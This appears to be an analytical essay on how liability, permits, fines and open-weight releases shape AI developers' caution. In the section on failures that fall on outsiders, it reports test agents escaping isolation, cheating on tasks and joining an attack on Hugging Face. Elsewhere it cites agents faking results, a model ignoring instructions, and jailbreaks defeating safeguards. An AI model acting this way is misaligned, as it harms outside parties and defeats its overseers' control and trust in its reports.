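| Company's assets | Saved by first precaution | Saved by second | Saved by third | Precautions worth buying | Remaining chance of an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million or more | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | 3 | 0.25% |
| $50 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 | 2 | 0.5% |
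| $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 0 | 2% |

A company with less than $20 million would not buy even the first precaution.

The problem is smaller if a company has to pay only when it was negligent. Suppose courts define reasonable care as taking all three precautions. The company with $50 million can then spend $600,000 on them and owe nothing after an accident. If it buys only two, its expected cost is $650,000: $400,000 for the precautions and $250,000 in damages. It therefore buys the third. The company with $1 million still buys none, because its expected loss without them is only $20,000.

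Having few assets also makes a company more willing to release a dangerous product. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The break-even formula gives a similar result for an AI developer. If a successful release would earn $5 million and a failure would do $100 million of harm, a developer that can pay for the full harm needs about a 95% chance of success to break even, while one with $1 million in assets needs about 17%.

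A rich company may also escape paying because nobody traces the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should separate this problem from an inability to pay. If victims could trace only one accident in ten, the first precaution would save a solvent company just $100,000, so the company would not buy it. A court could correct for this by multiplying damages by ten, but that would have no effect on a company with only $1 million to lose. AI harms may often be hard to trace, since someone deceived by an AI-written message seldom knows which model wrote it.

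Shavell's model explains why a poor company may take less care than a rich one. It is less useful for comparing the leading AI companies, which can all pay for most accidents. But for the worst harms, even the richest developers are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the full damages. A company worth $100 billion would treat a $1 trillion disaster as if it cost a tenth as much.

### When a regulator can stop the product

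Driverless taxi companies need permits, which they can lose after an accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

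Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

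The fines were tiny by comparison, about $2.1 million in total: $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 in a criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. All three concerned what Cruise had failed to tell investigators about the crash. Losing the permit did far more damage, though General Motors also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the service when it gave up on it.

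Waymo, Cruise's main rival, lost part of its business before anyone was hurt. In May 2026 passengers filmed its cars driving through freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides and updated its software in a voluntary recall, and the cars were about to return at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). But they kept entering construction zones. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from California's freeways, calling the service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

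Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. Three of these, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are outside California, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), and the order did not cover them. Waymo may have thought the cars were unsafe there too, or wanted to avoid similar orders from other states. It had a lot to protect, because its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

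Permits can also influence companies that have little money. If the company with $1 million in assets expected to earn another $49 million from its service, it would have $50 million to lose if an accident ended the service. It would buy two precautions instead of none. But a company that expected to close within a year would have little future income to lose. California requires no such permit for a chatbot or an image generator, so developers of these products have less to fear from a failure that harms others.

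### Two chatbots that made things up

In November 2022 Meta and OpenAI released language models two weeks apart. Meta had trained its model, Galactica, on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and said it could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (Heaven, 2022) reports that users found Galactica inventing papers and crediting some of them to real scientists. The model also wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Meta took the public demo down after three days.

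OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November with a warning that it sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. ChatGPT also invented references, but OpenAI kept it online, and it gained a million users in five days.

Meta withdrew Galactica and OpenAI kept ChatGPT available, but neither did so because of a court or regulator. Meta had presented Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, so every false answer undermined its purpose. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an experiment in conversation and trained it to refuse some harmful requests. Meta also had more reason to fear another scandal after years of criticism over misinformation on Facebook. These differences explain Meta's greater caution better than its much greater wealth does, though the wealth explanation fits Shavell's model.

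OpenAI also had more to gain than Meta. Galactica earned Meta nothing, and Meta's advertising business did not need it. OpenAI was little known outside the industry, and ChatGPT made it famous. OpenAI's break-even success rate was therefore lower than Meta's, even if a failure would have hurt both companies equally.

### Rich companies that still take risks

The Grok scandal is harder to blame on a lack of money. In January 2026, while users were making sexualised images of real people with Grok, its developer, xAI, announced that it had raised $20 billion. In February SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, bought the company. The scandal may still hurt xAI, but it did not stop investors from funding the company at the time.

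xAI did suffer other losses. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying customers, then said a few days later that it would stop the tool from putting real people in revealing clothing. Since xAI could introduce this restriction within weeks, it could probably have done so before the release, and it seems to have valued the restriction more once governments became involved.

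Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's distinction may help here. xAI could have paid damages, but the harm was spread over many people, most of whom were unlikely to sue, and the company could try to blame the users who requested the images. Looser rules also attracted users and attention. A wealthy company can therefore profit from taking little care if it expects to pay for only a small part of the harm.

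### A company with little left to take

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, comes closer to Shavell's judgment-proof company. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology, with most of the money going to buy out its investors, and rehired its two founders. Two months later a mother sued both companies over her teenage son's death, and other families later sued too. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several of these cases.

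Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. That is about 1% of what Google had reportedly paid. If victims still had claims of $100 million against the company, the sale could cover less than a third of them, even if no other creditor received anything.

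Families who sued both Character.AI and Google were not limited to what Character.AI could pay, because Google had much more money. A victim's compensation can therefore depend on who else they can hold responsible.

The lawsuits probably changed how Character.AI treated children. In November 2025, more than a year after the first family sued, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits may not have caused the company's bankruptcy, because it had also lost its founders and had to compete with much larger firms. Character.AI says the service will keep running under its new owner, without the accounts or data of users under 18.

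### Failures that fall on outsiders

OpenAI has written safety policies, tests its models before release and publishes the results. But in July 2026 it lost control of a test, and the consequences fell on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined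 anyway.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. Delaying its release would therefore not have prevented the attack, and a developer that is careful about what it releases can still endanger outsiders during testing.

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost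 of protecting themselves" from such experiments.

If a test escapes, some of the harm falls on other companies. Unless they sue or a regulator steps in, OpenAI saves the full cost of any precaution it skips but bears only part of the damage. This is the incentive in Shavell's model, even though OpenAI has plenty of money.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives some support to the claim that the problem is shared. It reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against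 their users' intentions. The problem is therefore common, but it could still result from too little care.

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, though California does not need to show such intent. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between pure accident and deliberate harm. It adds that placing a case on this spectrum requires knowledge of a company's internal decisions, which outsiders generally lack.

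OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, did not pay them, and let them publish their findings, although it could remove confidential information. But California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. If that is true, the state may find it hard to judge how careful OpenAI was.

The suit seeks a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter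 more than either penalty, because it might slow the company's research.

### How much can Europe fine?

The EU's AI Act ties its maximum fines to company size. For banned practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, it is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

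For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, 3% would be €300 million. A start-up with €1 million in turnover could face a fine of €15 million, but if it had only €1 million in assets, it could pay at most €1 million. For banned practices, small companies face the lower of the two limits, so the same start-up could owe at most €70,000. The fines are therefore most likely to deter companies large enough to pay them.

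The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe could fine a company for a failure in a released model but not for a similar failure in the company's laboratory.

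The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Like the loss of Cruise's permit, that restriction could cost a large developer more than the fine.

### Do penalties explain caution?

Most of the penalties in these cases were small or came late. Cruise's fines were about 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in, and xAI raised billions during its scandal. A company considering only fines would often find it cheaper to take the risk.

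Companies do seem to change their behavior once penalties become likely. xAI restricted its image tool after governments intervened, Character.AI restricted children's accounts after families sued, and Waymo stopped freeway rides after losing its permission in California. Comparing the same company before and after a threat is more informative than comparing two companies, because its owners, staff and wealth stay much the same. But bad publicity often came at the same time as the legal threat, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

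Penalties do less to explain which developers hold back before anything goes wrong. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview without a court order, while xAI promoted an image generator with few restrictions. Both companies could raise billions of dollars and operated under American law, so the difference must come largely from something else.

One possibility is that some developers care about the people they might harm. In Shavell's model the company counts only its own losses, but even a little concern for others can change the result. Suppose the founders of the company with $1 million in assets cared one-fifth as much about each dollar of harm they could not pay for as about each dollar of their own. They would then weigh an accident as a $20.8 million loss, and the first precaution would be worth $208,000 to them, just enough to justify buying it.

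Staff can have a similar effect even when their managers care less. If a company's best researchers would leave over a reckless release, losing them adds to the harm a failure does to the company. This applies only where staff object and can easily find other jobs, so a company that hires people who are comfortable with risk largely avoids it.

Caution can also be profitable. A hospital or bank may pay more for a model from a developer it trusts, and that developer would lose these customers by releasing something dangerous. A company that sells entertainment to people who want fewer restrictions may lose customers if it adds more. The developer that sells to hospitals and banks will look more responsible even if both companies care only about profit. Some developers also make their caution depend on what their rivals do.

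The cases are a poor sample because they are all well known. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, overrepresents attention-grabbing cases because it relies on journalists. Companies that took risks without consequences are less likely to appear, as are companies that quietly cancelled a release. These omissions make it harder to tell how often failure harms reckless developers less than careful ones.

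## Do open-weight releases pass capabilities to people who do not fear failure?

xAI, Character.AI and Waymo could all change course after a failure because they still controlled their products. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. If it later discovers a serious danger, it can stop offering the download, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it, alter it and pass it on.

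### What a developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards on existing copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Most of these losses mean that a criminal faces fewer consequences for a failed attempt.

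Criminals can save work by removing the refusals from a downloaded model, because they have to do it only once. With a closed model, they lose time to each refusal, and the developer may soon block any trick that gets past it.

Open weights make failed attempts safer for attackers because no model provider is monitoring them. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the operators worked through Claude, and it then warned the victims. If the group had run its own copy of a model, the targets would have had to notice the attack themselves. In the earlier calculation with a 5% success rate per attempt, cutting the chance that a failure ends the campaign from 20% to 2% raised the attacker's chance of eventual success from about 21% to 72%. Escaping the provider's monitoring would probably help less, because other observers could still detect the attack.

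Bans matter most to criminals who lose little else when they fail. The scammer who loses a $5 account with each failure needs a 1% success rate to break even. If the account is with an AI company, downloading a model removes that loss and lowers the required success rate to 0.01%. Even if running the model privately raised the cost per attempt tenfold, to 50 cents, the scammer would need only a 0.1% success rate. But downloading a model doesn't remove the loss if the $5 goes on a dating profile or an email address, because dating sites and email providers can still ban those.

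Because developers cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded, their own mistakes become permanent. Imagine a model that causes $1 million of harm a month. A developer that hosts the model, notices the harm after two months and withdraws it limits the harm to $2 million. If the model can be downloaded, it could do $24 million of harm over two years, and the developer might never find out. The developer is also unlikely to pay for the harm, because victims would have to trace it to a model that a stranger altered and ran. Publication can therefore increase the harm a mistake does to the public while reducing what the developer pays for it.

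Some of these dangers fade over time. A model that attacks software becomes less useful as owners repair the flaws it can find, but a model that makes convincing fake nude images stays as harmful as it was at release.

### How long is the lag?

These advantages would matter less if downloadable models were years behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure the diffusion lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI has measured the lag in general ability, in *Open-weight models*, and in hacking, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI tested the models on its own hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive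 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that rates models by how long the hacking tasks they complete would take a person.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best Chinese model) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American model) | 177 days |
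| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | Open models as a group | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | Open models as a group | 8–10 months |

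Part of the spread comes from measuring the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Barry's figure dates from 16 October, at least six weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so the lag on release was probably closer to five months.

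The choice of test can matter even more. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, so by this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind when its weights came out, compared with two months on Raschka's general index. But open models can also lag less in hacking than they do overall. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that model about four months behind in hacking and six months overall.

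Longer tasks also reveal weaknesses that short ones do not. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack. Public test scores may overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular examined GLM-5.3's successes in finding planted software flaws and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of them. Closed models also use memorised answers, so it is hard to say how much this distorts the gap.

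All of the figures are imprecise. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind Epoch AI's hacking index come from only a few tests. Raschka adds that laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In the Lyptus study, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With a lag of 5.7 months, open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can, but twice as long as open models could half a year earlier.

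AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. Five months is about a third of the 471 days that hospitals take on average to deploy a fix. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's hacking index. By then, software developers had fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

### Hardware, money and skill

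Criminals who have a model's weights still need hardware that can run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers with Nvidia's data-centre chips, which few criminals own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A criminal who wants a private copy at home may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests. The forum members studied by Hughes and colleagues complained that their offline models were slow and poor.

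Renting a server or paying a hosting company is easier. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. A hosting company can in principle monitor its customers and ban them, so a criminal who uses one gives up some of the advantage of open weights, though perhaps not much.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used hosted versions of GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. They called it a security exercise, and no company's safeguards stopped them. The model analyzed fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and used them to build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, in as little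 as 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments and a realistic test environment, or over $16,000 per version. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome and failed. A beginner with $1,000 could not have repeated their work from scratch, but a skilled group could, and then sell the finished attack to less skilled people, as criminals already do with other tools. The buyers would still have to lure victims to the page and turn stolen passwords into money.

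### Compared with what?

Much of the debate about publishing weights goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which argues that evidence that an open model can help with a crime proves little, because the criminal may already have a search engine, a closed model or a free script. It argues that critics of openness should instead measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do.

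Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An evaluator identifies a threat, works out how serious it already is, and checks how well existing defences deal with it. The evaluator looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Most of the misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed skipped some of these steps.

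In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

The forum evidence supports their caution where criminals already had free scripts, but supports it less for fake nude images, which few people could make convincingly before image generators.

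But the result depends heavily on which model evaluators use as the baseline. If they compare each open model only with the previous one, five releases that each make an attack 10% more profitable may all look harmless, though together they raise the profit by 61%. The result also depends on closed models' safeguards, because an open model as capable as the best closed one adds little if criminals can easily misuse the closed one, but much more if its safeguards work.

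### What tests have found

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous someone could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The altered version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology it was slightly better than existing open models, but not by enough to change much. This was a stronger test than asking an unaltered model harmful questions, since criminals can alter a model too. But the results apply only to that one model and to how it compared with the other models available that summer.

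The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, took a less favourable view of openness in general. It acknowledged the benefits for research and for users with little money, but warned that developers cannot recall open-weight models and that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

Chinese developers then released much stronger models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

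A success rate of one in ten would be useless to most employers, but a criminal who can try again unnoticed might accept it. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attempts would be riskier. Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the best models at writing exploits. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, whereas the best models did so in 20.

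Newer models have gone further. In October, Pogorelec reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. By December, AISI had found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5. Conclusions about marginal risk drawn in 2024 or 2025 are therefore of little use for judging these models.

Safeguards gave mixed results even before anyone tampered with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks, but refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. Refusals seem to depend heavily on how testers word a request.

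Z.ai took some care with the next version, GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at attacking software and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past these controls between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Irregular also saw no refusals.

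All these tests measure what a model can do, not what criminals have done with it. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals relied mainly on mainstream companies' products, but their data are too early to show how criminals use the newest open-weight models. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets the warning as an admission that nobody could now keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them.

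### Who needs open weights?

Many careful users have good reasons to run a model themselves. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers. A company can adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years, because no provider can change it or switch it off. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

Defenders may also need a model that does not refuse. To check whether a flaw is dangerous, a security tester often has to write the same exploit a criminal would, and a closed model's safeguards may block both. Vetted access can help some defenders, but not those who must keep their data in-house. Graphistry, a security company, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Firefox experiment also helped defenders by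 uncovering a previously unknown flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported and Mozilla repaired.

Openness also limits the power of a few large companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers use a small model that works without a phone signal to diagnose disease in cassava plants, and a Swiss public consortium has published a national model along with its training data. If only a handful of companies controlled AI, projects like these would depend on those companies' prices and priorities.

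Some of these examples do not require dangerous models. A program that recognises cassava disease cannot break into a bank, so a developer could publish it and still withhold its best hacking model. This approach does less to answer the argument about power, because a country that can download only weak models still depends on foreign companies for the strong ones.

Careful users may also get less from an open model than criminals do. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. A bank would worry about a model that ignores its instructions, but a thief who only wants a working exploit may not care how the model found it.

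### Operators who take no precautions

Most plans for controlling advanced AI assume that whoever runs it wants to keep it under control. This is reasonable to assume of a large laboratory, even one that makes mistakes, but less so of everyone who can download a model. A hobbyist or a small start-up could give an AI agent money and internet access and leave it running unsupervised. They might intend no harm, but they could not pay for much of the damage if the agent caused any.

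OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them. Someone who ran an open-weight model without trying to isolate it would be less likely to notice such an attack, and the model's developer would not be monitoring it either. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the damage for now, but they are only months behind.

A single developer can also make a capability public. If nine laboratories withhold it and a tenth publishes it, anyone can download it. Raschka's figures show that a single country could do little about this. If American companies stopped publishing weights, the best open model would still be Chinese and three months behind. If Chinese companies stopped, the lag would double to about six months. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

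A serious reply to this argument is that careful developers will still have the strongest models, and defenders can use them against weaker ones that someone has released or lost control of. This is more convincing for a large technology company than for a school or a volunteer who maintains free software. The school or volunteer may have neither access to the strongest models nor anyone to act on the results.

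### Can developers build the limits in?

If nobody can supervise a downloaded model, developers could try to publish models that never had the dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. This remained true even after further training on up to 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the missing material, a far better result than earlier methods had achieved.

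The protection had a large gap, because filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it. A criminal with the right documents or a search tool might therefore not need the model to have learned that information in training. The models tested were also far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a more capable model might infer some of what the filter had removed.

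Filtering suits biology better than most of the crimes discussed so far. Dangerous biological knowledge is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove much of it without harming the model's other uses. Hacking, by contrast, draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and repair. Romance fraud needs little more than the ability to write a pleasant message, which no developer would remove.

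Developers can also try to train a model so that its safeguards survive later changes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the test could defeat such defences. A developer can test only the attacks it thinks of, and it cannot strengthen the published copies when somebody finds a new attack.

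Resistance to tampering also has to stop even the most determined attacker. If removing the safeguards cost $50,000, few fraudsters would pay, but one group could do it and share the altered model with 1,000 others, which works out to about $50 each. AISI thinks several methods together could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. The methods also work only if developers choose to use them, and a company that markets its model partly for its ability to find software flaws has little reason to filter that ability out.

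## Does caution hand the lead to careless developers?

A developer that filters its training data or spends three more months on tests may fall behind one that does neither. Some people conclude that caution is dangerous, because worse actors will win if careful developers slow down. Whether this is right depends on who those actors are and what they could win.

### Who the rivals are

In *Could fear of AI pose the biggest risk of all to humanity?* (2023), Lauhde noted that hackers do not have to think about certification, testing or regulation, and feared that excessive rules for everyone else would let "the criminals pull ahead". One example of an excessive rule was a draft European requirement that training data be free from error, although a review of ten major data sets had found an average error rate of 3.4%.

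Lauhde's argument is mainly about using AI, where it has some force. If a bank waits two years to adopt a good fraud detector, thieves have two more years to defraud its customers. But Lauhde also wrote that criminals were already using AI in more advanced ways than law-abiding people were, and the evidence from underground forums does not support that.

The argument that caution hands the lead to criminals is weak when applied to developing AI. Criminals rarely train their own models, so they cannot overtake the companies whose models they use. If every leading developer paused for six months, criminals would also have to wait for better models. If only the careful developers paused, the others would take the lead, and criminals could use the models those developers released in the meantime.

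Governments are more plausible rivals. Lohn notes that states have large teams and secret capabilities, and are the only attackers that can claim a legitimate use for hacking. He adds that some criminal groups work under a government's protection or direction, and that some include state hackers earning money on the side. A model built for a spy agency could therefore end up helping criminals.

The rivals that matter are reckless companies and states that can train a leading model or steal one.

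### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

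Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is, even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now slightly more likely, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

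s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the result is more than 1.

Under the formula, extra competitors are dangerous because a team that would probably have lost anyway gives up little by cutting its precautions. The results for an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 show that information can be dangerous too.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
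| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's laboratories publish test scores within weeks of each other, so they know more about their own capability and their rivals'.

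Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the relative importance of capability, at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

When every team knows the standings, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety of 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. That would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1, which is no better than a 60% chance of a rival's success worth 0.5, so it has no reason to catch up.

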